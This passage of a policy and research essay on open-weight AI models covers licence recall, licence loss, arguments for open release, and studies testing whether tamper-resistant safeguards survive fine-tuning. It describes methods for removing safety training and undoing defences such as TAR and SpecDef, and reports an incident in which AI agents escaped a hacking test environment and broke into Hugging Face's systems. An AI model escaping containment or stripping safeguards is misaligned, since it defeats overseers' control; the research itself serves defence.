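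With an M-licence, Microsoft could have told OctoAI to stop, and OctoAI would probably have obeyed because it had customers and a public address. But Microsoft might have struggled to meet the proposal's conditions, since it had skipped a test but had not found a fault. The draft clause requires "reasonably demonstrable assumptions", and a developer that doesn't yet know whether its model is dangerous may have none. Yet a recall would do the most good at that stage, because few people have downloaded the model.

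In August 2024, the company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its original page on Hugging Face. The model was almost two years old, and a great deal of software relied on it. Programs could no longer fetch the weights from that page, but people soon set up a mirror on the same site, and copies on users' own disks were unaffected. The mirror was legitimate because the licence allowed people to share the model as long as they passed on its restrictions.

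Hosting platforms have removed models for breaking licence terms, though not reliably. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the site took down several models that imitated the Chinese president singing. In one case, a Hugging Face co-founder said that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of separate underlying software, and that the site's own rules forbid impersonation without consent. The site kept hosting similar models of President Biden's voice.

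Public authorities have also acted where model developers have not. *The Mirage* mentions a lawsuit that San Francisco's city attorney brought against companies that had altered open models to make sexual images of people without their consent.

### How licence terms get lost

A revocation can only work if people know which terms apply to their copy. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured how often software keeps the terms of the models it uses. They collected data on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, then searched GitHub for Python programs that mentioned any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. They kept only code that loaded a model rather than just naming it in a comment, which left 136,375 software projects using 6,999 models.

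By the study's rules, 128,568 of the 362,424 links between a model and a project (35.5%) broke the model's licence. In 85% of these cases, a project under a permissive licence used a model with a special machine-learning licence, such as Gemma's. Only 0.4% of the projects that used such models kept a licence of that kind.

The result depends heavily on the rules. When the researchers used the European Commission's licence-matching tool, it flagged 3.2% of the same links. That tool has no rules for machine-learning licences, so Jewitt and colleagues wrote some after reading the licences, including a duty for applications to carry the original terms along. Many projects, however, contain only the model's name, and the user's computer fetches the weights from Hugging Face. Someone may share such a project's code under the MIT licence without claiming anything about the weights, so 35.5% probably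 overstates how many breaches a court would find. The figure is still discouraging for recall, because somebody who installs one of these projects sees a permissive licence and no sign that the model's developer could end their right to use it.

Makers of derivative models drop terms too. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that when a derivative carried a different licence from its parent, the change was mostly from a restrictive licence to a permissive one. When Gemma's licence changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain none of Google's restrictions on use. Somebody could relabel an M-Apache model as Apache just by dropping the "M" from the licence's name.

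An M-licence would be especially vulnerable to this, because the developer's notice is supposed to be passed on in the small text files that hold licences and credits. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked those files in 28,724 chains where the dataset, the model and the application all had permissive labels. Of the 4,077 models, 95.8% lacked the full text of their licence. Where a model did include its licence and copyright notice, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept the notice. If revocation notices were passed on at the same rate, about one application in 17 would carry them.

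If a model's licence text is missing, the user may have no valid permission to use the weights if copyright covers them, and the developer may have no contract to enforce if it doesn't.

Gagnon and colleagues acknowledge that the notice might not reach users. Git, the system that Hugging Face and GitHub use to store and copy files, has no "kill switch" and no way to push a change of licence to people who have made copies. People who could pass the notice on may have abandoned their projects. Developers could ask users to join an email list, but they would have to maintain it, and some users would see the request as gatekeeping. Their proposal therefore relies on others for much of the work. Platforms could notify everyone who had copied a model through them, and the scanning tools that companies already use to find outdated or badly licensed software could flag revoked models. However, a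 scanner that relies on labels would miss a derivative whose maker had changed the licence.

### Which holders would comply

Companies are the easiest users to reach by revoking a licence. They have lawyers, assets and a reputation, and many already scan their software for licence problems. A revocation would stop a hospital or a bank from using a faulty model, though often only after it had tested a replacement.

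**Cloud and hosting companies** matter more than their number suggests, because each may serve thousands of customers and can cut them off under its own contracts. Databricks' terms for Google's models, for example, allow it to suspend a customer at once on suspicion of a breach. Meta's Apache licence for Muse Glimmer is permanent, but NVIDIA runs the model as a trial service under its own terms and can end anyone's permission to use it there. Few people can run the largest models themselves, so a developer that persuaded a dozen hosts could remove most of the public's access to them. This would work less well for Muse Glimmer, which is small enough for consumer hardware and, as NVIDIA stresses, needs neither cloud infrastructure nor a network connection.

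Platforms such as Hugging Face can stop new downloads from their own pages. In the United States, a copyright owner can send a platform a formal notice, and the platform keeps its protection from liability if it removes the material. A developer that has revoked a licence could send such a notice. The procedure covers only copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, but a cautious platform might remove the model anyway.

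A developer mostly can't enforce a revocation against individuals with a copy at home, because it doesn't know who they are and suing one of them would cost more than it achieved. Holders abroad are a further problem. Meta and Google require disputes to go to courts in California, and a developer would then have to get the judgment enforced in the holder's own country.

For the ten would-be weapon makers in the earlier example, a revocable licence would change nothing. Anybody who uses Gemma to build a weapon is already breaking Google's terms, so Google can end their agreement and require them to delete the model. A revocable licence would let Google do the same with users who have kept to the rules, if their model turned out to be faulty. This could do a lot to prevent wrong drug doses, provided that the notice reached the people who needed it.

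## The case for open release without recall

Hosting, leases and revocable licences are all meant to preserve a developer's power over copies of its model. Many companies, researchers and civil-liberties groups argue that developers should give up that power, because people gain more from weights nobody can take back and a release usually adds little danger.

In July 2026 much of the technology industry endorsed this view. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, urges American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the letter was prompted by the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. The day before the letter, two members of Congress had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act,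 which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down.

Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including NVIDIA, Amazon and, after some delay, OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign. The Italian technology magazine Digitalic (2026) points out that the signatories have commercial motives. NVIDIA, for instance, sells the chips that run both open and closed models, and Meta has built part of its strategy on downloadable models. But groups with much less money at stake make most of the same arguments.

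The US government had already studied the question, after an October 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to report on it. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, collected 332 comments, including MIRI's. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for later models. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for now and to watch for signs of danger.

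### Scrutiny and research

In a black-box test, an auditor can only send questions to a hosted model and read its answers. With the weights, the auditor can run a white-box test, which also examines the calculations inside the model. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), an American civil-liberties organisation, told NTIA that black-box testing amounts to looking for problems by trial and error. Small changes in a question can produce very different answers, so the results are less reliable.

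CDT's example is a study of racial bias in language models. GPT-4 was more likely to suggest the death penalty when a defendant's statement was in African American English than when it was in standard American English. Models that showed no open racism still had this hidden bias, and larger models had more of it. The researchers couldn't run all their tests on GPT-4 because it was closed.

Work on open models can also help people who use closed ones. Researchers used Vicuna, a chatbot built on Meta's Llama, to find attacks they could then try on GPT-4.

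Open weights also let scientists repeat an experiment on exactly the same model. CDT cites a review of more than 400 papers on AI and medical images of Covid-19 patients, in which almost all the best papers relied on open models. Careful teams may prefer open models, so the review doesn't prove that openness improved the work. Still, a recall that replaced the weights with a corrected version would prevent exact repeats.

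Leases would be a particular problem for these researchers, since trusted hardware works by hiding the weights from the machine's owner.

Supporters of openness often cite the open-source software saying that "with enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". CDT doubts that it fully applies to AI. People can't read model weights the way a programmer reads code, and those who want a dangerous behaviour won't install a fix that removes it.

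### Private use, small languages and specialised work

Open weights let a hospital keep its patient records in the building, and CDT notes that some open models, such as Mistral 7B, are small enough to run on a laptop without an internet connection. A leased model offers the same privacy, so privacy is an argument for letting people hold the weights, but it is an argument for letting them keep the weights permanently only where they have old computers or no regular connection.

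Open weights also help people whom large firms neglect. Most of the leading open models of early 2024 worked mainly in English, but researchers used Llama 2 to build models for Southeast Asian languages. This kind of adaptation can be cheap. Alpaca, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, cost less than $600 to make, and its makers found that it performed about as well as GPT-3.5. In an example from NTIA, a company that turns an open model into a therapy chatbot can add filters for harmful mental-health advice that the original developer might never have considered, because it had to think about every possible use.

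Gomes makes a similar argument about countries. Most can't train a leading model because they lack the chips, but they can download a smaller one and adapt it on ordinary servers.

Gomes argues that cheap hosted models don't remove the need for a model of one's own, because the user still depends on the provider. He cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. He says a ministry that uses a cheap foreign service still sends its data abroad and gains no ability to adapt a model to its own laws and language. This seems right for ministries with staff who can do the adapting. For the others, a cheap hosted service may be more useful than model weights.

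### Tools for defenders

The signatories of the July letter argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses and respond. For example, during a test of hacking ability that same month, AI agents running on OpenAI's closed models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Digitalic, Hugging Face said it had used a Chinese open-weight model in its defence, partly because some American commercial models refused requests needed for the security work.

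A host could give vetted defenders a version with fewer refusals, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But a company under attack may not have been vetted yet, and its permission can lapse or the host can withdraw it. A company can download an open model without waiting for approval, although the attacker can download it too.

In Anthropic's statement, published three days after the letter, Amodei doubts that defenders would always have the advantage. He worries that capable models might let somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. In computer security, a defender with the same model as the attacker can find the same flaw and repair it, sometimes within hours, but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast. Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to be tested before release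 to determine which kind of danger they pose.

### Less power for a few companies

The July letter calls a small number of closed models "single points of failure". If most organisations rely on three providers, one break-in or bad update can affect them all, and outsiders may not be able to tell what went wrong. The signatories also expect open weights to create competition in models, chips, cloud services and applications.

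According to research from MIT's Sloan School of Management, reported by Digitalic, closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average, yet they handle about 80% of the text that passes through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. Moving more of the work to open models could save an estimated $25 billion.

CDT worries about culture as well as markets. When a handful of companies run the models, they also decide what knowledge and expression the models allow. And if many employers screen job applicants with the same model, its quirks can lead them all to reject the same people. Open weights give employers alternatives, but NTIA warns that one very popular open model could have the same effect.

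NTIA also doubted that open weights would do much for competition among the developers of the most advanced models, because computing power, data and skilled staff would remain scarce. Open weights could even make the market look more diverse than it is. NTIA expected more benefit for companies that build products on the models, since a start-up can do so without paying a model developer or fearing that the developer will cut off its access once the start-up becomes a rival.

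### The marginal-risk argument

None of this would justify publishing a model that was likely to cause a disaster. Supporters therefore need an argument about danger, and the usual one concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. It runs roughly like this:

1. The relevant danger of a release is the harm it adds, and harm that would happen anyway doesn't count.
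2. People who would misuse the model can already get comparable help elsewhere.
3. So the release adds little harm.
4. Blocking it would take away the benefits of openness.
5. So governments should allow it.

Whether open release adds risk depends on what it is compared with. NTIA compared open models with closed models, other technology such as search engines, and open models that people already had. It counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from all three. By that standard, NTIA found in 2024 that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. A weapon maker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

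The argument doesn't always favour release. NTIA found that open image generators had increased the risk of sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, compared with both closed models and older tools. Open models had removed the need for skill and time to make realistic fakes. NTIA also warned against accepting an unsafe open model on the grounds that equally unsafe systems exist.

The argument that misusers can get comparable help elsewhere is fairly strong when an open model is years behind the best closed ones, but weaker when the open model is near the frontier, as Kimi K3 was. Search engines and older open models can't match such a model, so the only comparable help comes from hosted models, whose developers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts.

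Suppose researchers rate models from 0 to 100 on how much they help with a dangerous task. The best hosted model would score 90 without safeguards, but its safeguards and monitoring limit an attacker to 50. The best open model already available scores 40. A new open model that scores 45 adds nothing, because the attacker can already get 50 from the hosted model. One that scores 85 gives the attacker 35 points more than before once somebody removes its safeguards. Comparing it with the hosted model's 90 would miss this increase.

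The hosted model's safeguards may be worse than this assumes. Gomes points out that the cheap fine-tuning that broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training went through OpenAI's own service, so hosted models are also at risk. If an attacker could get 80 from the hosted model, the new open model would add only 5. But the host can fix the safeguards or withdraw the model, and the open model would then add more than it did at release.

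Anthropic's defence of Fable 5, that other models could find the same vulnerabilities, was a marginal-risk argument too.

Tse and colleagues note that small marginal risks can build up over successive releases even when each one looks acceptable. If each of ten releases gives an attacker 10% more help than the one before, the last gives about 2.6 times as much help as the original model, yet each developer can truthfully say that its own model added little. Since nobody can withdraw the earlier releases, the baseline for comparison never falls.

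### Why some people want weights nobody can recall

In the July letter, the signatories list among the risks of open weights that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Among the benefits, they say that customers won't be locked into one provider or lose the abilities they have built up. Both points describe the same situation, because a developer that can't control the copies can't take them away from the people who depend on them.

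People who build products on AI models told CDT that frequent changes to closed models and their terms of service made it harder to keep contracts with clients and maintain stable software. A company that has fine-tuned a hosted model usually can't move it to another provider. With open weights, it can switch hosts or run the model in-house.

A developer that promises never to withdraw a hosted model might still withdraw it if it runs out of money, changes owners or receives a government order like the one Anthropic received over Fable 5. If the developer publishes the weights, people with copies can keep using the model whatever happens to the developer. The researchers who adapted Llama 2 to Southeast Asian languages didn't have to rely on Meta staying interested in their work. People with a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 hardly noticed when Runway deleted the original.

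Permanent access is the one benefit of open release that no form of recall can preserve. Leases can provide privacy, and a generous host can let researchers study a model in depth, but anyone who can stop dangerous copies can also stop useful ones. Some people who build on a model would rather not have to judge how the holder of that power might use it in ten years.

Open-source licences give users the same assurance in law. CDT describes open source as software under a licence that "allows unrestricted use and modification". A Responsible AI Licence doesn't meet this definition because it forbids some uses, even if the permission is otherwise permanent. The M-licences that Gagnon and colleagues propose are further from it, since a user might face no restrictions on the day they download a model and a complete ban a year later.

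Such a licence also undermines the open-source practice of combining work and passing it on. Someone who builds a medical tool on an M-licensed model can't offer a hospital a lasting right to use it, because the model's developer could end that right. The hospital would have to ask about the terms of every component.

### What it should take to block a release

The founder of Drupal, open-source software for running websites, supports open weights but accepts in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) that the best argument for restricting a release is that nobody can reverse it. If a model made catastrophic harm much easier, publication could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. The developer would also be deciding for people who had no say, including people in other countries who would never use the model.

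The founder replies that governments should block a release only on extraordinary evidence. They should have clear evidence both that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of just sending people to another country or website. "Catastrophic" here means mass casualties or something comparable, so fraud and faulty products don't count. In July 2026 the founder had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that level, but thought one eventually would.

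Below that level, the founder would put duties on whoever controls each decision, much as governments set safety standards for cars and separately license drivers. Model developers would be responsible for testing, hosting sites for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for what the model is allowed to do, and users for deliberate misuse.

There are good reasons to set a high bar for restricting open models. NTIA warned that restrictions could drive investment and talent abroad and hold back safety research, and would do little if other countries kept publishing open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly argues that American rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and give up the lead in open models to other countries. Rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow would also protect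 those companies from competition.

But extraordinary evidence is hard to get before a release. Most research on what models can do uses already released models, so, as NTIA acknowledged, the evidence that would justify restricting a dangerous model may arrive only after its release. NTIA's solution was to test the leading closed models, because open ones tend to reach the same abilities later. It called the time in between the "policymaking runway". A year's runway gives a government time to study a danger and decide what to do, but the runway may be only weeks when open models are close to the frontier.

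The founder's test also treats a short delay like a permanent ban, although a government can end a delay that turns out to be a mistake. It seems reasonable to demand extraordinary evidence for a permanent ban, but a delay for testing should need less.

### Lower limits for open weights

Tse and colleagues propose a compromise that would keep open release as a normal choice but treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. Z.AI, which helped write the proposal, would be accepting a stricter limit on its own models.

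To illustrate with the invented scores from earlier, suppose society can tolerate an attacker getting up to 60 points of help. If a host's safeguards reliably take away 40 points, the host can offer a model that scores 100 without them. The developer of an open model has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, so under the same limit it can publish only a model that scores 60 or less after determined fine-tuning.

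That calculation would apply even if a developer could recall its weights. Because it can't, the developer needs a further margin for error. If tests sometimes underestimate a model by 10 points, a host that discovers the mistake can tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model. An open developer can do neither, so it might set its limit at 50.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers can publish a green-zone model if its risks stay broadly acceptable even after people modify it. They recommend staged or restricted access for yellow-zone models and would suspend the release of red-zone models. They also ask for more testing as a model approaches or passes the best closed ones, and much less for models well behind. Most open models would therefore face few demands, which partly addresses the worry about burdening small developers.

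The signatories of the July letter also support testing, but they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That conflicts with lower limits, which work only if developers act on test results before anyone is hurt. Critics can fairly reply that laboratory scores may exaggerate what attackers achieve in practice. Tse and colleagues accept that estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for open models than for hosted ones, and they say developers should report this uncertainty and take it into account.

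The limits can also rise. Tse and colleagues tie them to how well a society can withstand an attack, through measures such as better computer security and screening of DNA orders. A model too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable once DNA synthesis firms check every order for dangerous sequences, and a developer that has kept the weights can publish them then.

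## Do built-in safeguards survive changes to the weights?

Safeguards in the weights can make recalls rarer only if they last. Tamirisa and colleagues call TAR the first method to hold up under the demanding tests they considered, and conclude that progress is achievable. But most of the results described so far come from inventors testing their own methods. Other researchers have since usually found that safeguards added to a finished model can be removed, though filtering the training data has held up better.

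### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences, including TAR.

The team tried nine kinds of tampering on each model. Two used further training on harmless data, as an honest user might, and six used training on harmful data. The ninth left the weights alone and altered the model's internal signals while it ran. For each combination of model and tampering, a program tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result.

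An automated judge scored the answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer scores higher if it complies, gives specifics and sounds convincing, so a model that refuses everything scores close to 0.

Hossain and colleagues counted a result only if tampering lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%, for example from 45% to 40.5%. Without this rule, the program would favour models that agree to anything but no longer know much. When the team dropped the rule, one kind of tampering cut Qwen3-8B's general score from 59% to 18%. A model in that state would be of little use to a weapon maker, even if it seemed willing to help. Under the rule, defences such as SEAM, which work by making tampering ruin the model, also get credit.

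All 21 models exceeded 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Of the six kinds of tampering that used harmful data, the most effective averaged 0.84 across all the models and the least effective averaged 0.76, so a defence that blocked one of them would leave attackers with others almost as effective.

The score measures how readily a model complies and how plausible its answers are, not how dangerous it is. A small model may score 0.88 and still lack the information to help anyone make a weapon. Hossain and colleagues tested whether models keep refusing, but did not test defences that work by keeping dangerous information out of a model.

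Larger models did no better in a smaller set of trials, in which the team trained two of them on 64 harmful examples. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-weight version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the smaller Llama model.

Defended models did only slightly better than undefended ones. The highest harmfulness score was 0.88 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 0.87 with a defence called CRL, and 0.76 with one called TAR. But before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. TAR's lower harmfulness may therefore be partly due to the model being worse at answering any question.

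The team also rebuilt seven defences from their inventors' descriptions and applied them to three models. Four left the average score after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended result on both chat models. Two others cut the Llama models' general scores to 7–9%, and the models still gave harmful answers after tampering.

CRL did help against accidental weakening of safeguards. After training on harmless data, the CRL model averaged 0.26 for harmfulness, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. That is of some use to a law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts, even if it does nothing to stop an attacker.

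### Why inventors and outsiders get different results

Casper and colleagues compared what defence papers claim with what other teams have found. Developers of a defence often report that a model resisted thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best resistance that outsiders have confirmed is several hundred training steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat this comparison but give both figures in steps. One step usually processes several examples. At eight examples a step, 500 steps use 4,000 examples, so the difference in units may explain part of the gap, while the rest has more to do with how each team tests the defence.

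One cause is that results depend heavily on the settings the inventor chose. An earlier outside team re-ran the tests of TAR and of RepNoise, an older defence, and found that changing the random starting point, the training software, the schedule or the data was enough to overturn the original conclusions.

Rosati and colleagues found much the same with the learning rate. They tried to restore biosecurity knowledge to a TAR model and counted the training steps until it answered more than 60% of the test questions correctly. At the lowest of five rates, it answered only 31% correctly after 510 steps. At the next rate up, it passed 60% after about 126 steps, and at the highest after about 66. Someone who tested only the lowest rate would have found that TAR resisted 500 steps. Rosati and colleagues are promoting a rival method, but they also tested RepNoise, which Rosati helped to invent, and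 it failed in fewer steps than TAR at most rates.

Inventors of defences also stop testing them too soon. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack for longer. They applied six defences to four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, then trained each defended model for 3,375 steps, or three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. They did this at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during training.

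In all 72 runs, the model ended more harmful than it started, by an average of 0.37 on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale that Hossain and colleagues used. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference after three passes through the data. One defended Llama-2 model went from 0.013 to 0.393 while its general ability improved.

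However, a defence called VAA kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness score below 0.07 in every run, the strongest result for a defence in the study. The protected Zephyr had already lost a good deal of ability before the attack began, scoring 0.425 on the general tests against 0.664 for the ordinary version. With VAA on Qwen3, the attacked model was only moderately harmful and had lost almost half its ability, which arguably counts as a success too. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once. They acknowledge that their longest attack was limited, so VAA might fail on Zephyr after more training.

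They attribute the pattern to the defender having to move first. The defender chooses a defence, publishes the weights and can do nothing more. The attacker then sees the weights and decides how long to train. Defences such as TAR, which train against a short simulated attack, protect the model only near the weights that attack reaches, and a longer run moves the weights out of that region. Zloczower and colleagues tested defences built on the same principles as TAR and SEAM, but not TAR or SEAM themselves.

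These tests may assume a stronger attacker than the defences were built for. Hossain and colleagues checked this by tuning two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and data that was only 2% harmful. Against this attack, Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. But against the full-strength attack, both defences allowed scores of at least 0.82, however the team tuned them. So the inventors' claims can hold for careless users and people who try for a few minutes without holding for the ten would-be weapon makers.

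In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that two leading defences, TAR and SEAM, also failed against changes that need no training, though TAR failed less badly.

### A limit on slowing training

These tests don't rule out that somebody will find a better defence. But Rosati and colleagues proved that improving methods that slow harmful training, including their own SpecDef, wouldn't be enough.

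Let *M* be the largest strength, or singular value, in any of the model's tables of weights after the defender applies SpecDef. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who makes the model *k* times larger can reduce the largest strength to the *k*-th root of *M* without changing the model's answers.

Suppose the defender has raised *M* to a million. The largest strength is then 1,000 in a model twice the original size, 100 in one three times the original size, and 10 in one six times the original size. If the defender squares *M* to a trillion, the attacker needs a model 12 times the original size to get back to 10. Each squaring of *M* therefore only doubles the attacker's costs, which rise in proportion to the size of the model. The defender can't keep squaring *M* indefinitely, because computers store numbers with limited precision.

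The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The model's inputs and the parts between its tables of weights can't amplify signals without limit. This is roughly true of standard models, though extending the proof from simple networks to modern ones takes further technical conditions.
- The defender slows training by reshaping the tables of weights. Rosati and colleagues prove that, under the first assumption, nothing else can raise the curvature of the loss without limit.
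- The attacker understands the defence and can afford the larger model.

The proof doesn't need an attacker who can train a model from scratch or distil one, since Rosati and colleagues exclude both.

Researchers tried the attack on a small model with 360 million weights after applying SpecDef to all its layers. Undoing the defence required a model about four times as large when the defender's multiplier was 100,000, and about ten times as large when it was ten million. At the higher setting, an ordinary gaming computer could still run the attack, though memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

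According to the formula, a hundredfold increase in the multiplier should have raised the needed size by about 40%, but here it went up two and a half times. Rosati and colleagues explain that when a defender alters every layer, even moderate strengths multiply from one layer to the next. For Llama-3.1-8B, they had the computing power to test only one altered layer, so nobody has measured what it would take to undo SpecDef on a large model with every layer protected. It may take more than the small experiment suggests.

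Even so, removing the safeguards would have to be enormously expensive for them to substitute for recall. Rosati and colleagues think that needing a substantial training budget would deter only attackers with little skill or money, and wouldn't stop a state that wanted weapons.

The proof doesn't affect SpecDef's use against accidents, and it doesn't rule out defences that don't rely on slow training. Rosati and colleagues mention hardware checks and encryption, and I think filtered training data is another candidate. SpecDef raises *L*, the sharpest curvature of the loss, in the formula for the number of training steps. Rosati and colleagues see little hope in raising *D*, the distance the weights must travel, because a pretrained model is usually already close to what an attacker wants. That seems much less true of a model whose training data left out the relevant subject.

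### Why filtered data does better

Unlearning seems mostly to hide knowledge that is still in the weights. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought the knowledge back. They call filtering training data one of the most durable defences, and report that it does not reduce performance on unrelated tasks.

Rosati and colleagues compared a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with models that use the other defences. Few outside tests have made this comparison. The table shows how many training steps it took to raise each model's biosecurity score above 60%.

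| Model | Score before training | Steps at the second-highest learning rate | Steps at the highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 48.2% | 20 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with TAR | 29.0% | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered training data | 40.8% | Not reached after 510 | 126 |

The filtered model lasted longest at both rates, although it started closer to 60% than the TAR model did. At the second-highest rate, it had reached only 47.6% when the run ended. Still, 126 steps is not many, and Rosati and colleagues conclude that no earlier method withstood ordinary fine-tuning when they varied the learning rate. The filtered model also isn't a Llama, and even its unfiltered version learns poorly at low rates, so some of the difference may come from the underlying model.

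Two other teams have built filtered models and found the same advantage. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out individual tokens rather than whole documents, which reduced the unwanted ability just as much and harmed other abilities less. For example, a history of a city that mentions an epidemic could stay in the training data without its medical terms.

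Rathi and Radford also found that filtering works better as models grow, based on models spanning a hundredfold range of sizes. For the largest, they estimated a 7,000-fold slowdown on medical text, measured in computing power. That eases the worry that larger models will need stricter filtering, but even the largest model tested was small, with 1.8 billion weights, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has roughly 65 times as many.

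In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. While the model trained on filtered text, they regularly interrupted training to push the model away from medical knowledge. They then fine-tuned the finished model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. With 1 billion weights, this took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi were testing their own combined method, so the caution about TAR applies here too. Their finding that filtering beats unlearning is better evidence, because they had no stake in filtering alone.

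Developers of biological models already rely on filtering training data. The protein study reports that the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms, and that the data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. According to the study, earlier work had not tested how well this protection resists tampering in such models.

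Casper and colleagues say it is hard to tell why filtering failed on gpt-oss, because developers often don't publish how much data they removed.

### Supplying the missing information

In *Deep Ignorance*, the model that had never learned about biological threats could answer questions about them when the researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Casper and colleagues expect this to matter more as people connect models to search engines and other tools that find documents for them.

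With open weights, no host can detect and refuse requests that supply the unlearned information. Some unlearning methods stopped the model from using supplied documents, but further training undid their effect. Casper and colleagues know of no safeguard that both stops a model from using supplied information and survives tampering.

It isn't clear how much a supplied document helps a model trained on filtered data. Answering a question when the answer is on the page is much easier than planning months of laboratory work. Human experts search the web for answers in their own field better than other people do, so a model trained on filtered data might also search badly, misjudge sources and miss errors that a model trained on the full data would catch. Casper and colleagues say that nobody has directly tested this in large models. If the handicap is large, filtering is useful even against someone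 who can supply the relevant documents; otherwise it mainly protects against people who don't know what to look for.

Filtering also shares a weakness with the other defences, because training is cheap. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If a filter made restoring the knowledge 100 times as expensive, raising the price from $30 to $3,000, that would put off a curious student but not a group planning an attack, since only one member would have to pay. The need for data might stop such a group. To teach a model a subject it has never seen, the attacker needs a good collection of texts on it, and collecting dangerous texts takes knowledge that the attacker may have hoped to get from the model. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

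### What would settle the matter

Both sides could be right about their own tests. A defence that stops a 64-step attack on a model with 8 billion weights may do nothing against a month of work on a model a hundred times larger. To find out whether a defence holds, someone other than its inventor has to attack the model and report the resources they used.

A useful budget would specify how much harmful text the attacker had, how many steps they trained for, how much computing power they used and what it cost. Casper and colleagues complain that researchers measure budgets in several of these ways, which makes results hard to compare. Reporting the model's harmfulness throughout the attack, as Zloczower and colleagues did, would show whether the defence had failed, or was about to fail, when the budget ran out. Testers would also need to attack an undefended copy in the same way, and to set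 a limit on how much ability the model could lose, as Hossain and colleagues did.

The range of attacks tested matters as well. Casper and colleagues list several changes that researchers have rarely tried against defended models, including merging, distillation and storing the weights at lower precision. For filtered models, the tests should include attackers who supply documents, since that is the easiest way round the defence.

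The tests also have to use models near the frontier. Tse and colleagues report that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous ability more when the model is larger. Tests on small models therefore understate what an attacker gains. They may also understate the value of filtering, if Rathi and Radford's trend continues.

Developers have published little about whether safeguards survive changes to the weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that the leading open-weight developers thoroughly evaluate their models after removing the safeguards, and noted that Meta generally doesn't report figures for the dangerous abilities of its Llama models. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

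Outsiders can attack a published model, but they can't easily test filtering at this scale. A proper comparison requires training the model twice, once on the full data and once on the filtered data, and few outside groups could pay for even one training run. The developer would have to train a filtered version, perhaps at a moderately large size, and let outsiders attack it. Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access to the weights before an open release, when the developer can still act on what they find.

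## Can hardware enforce a recall against its owner?

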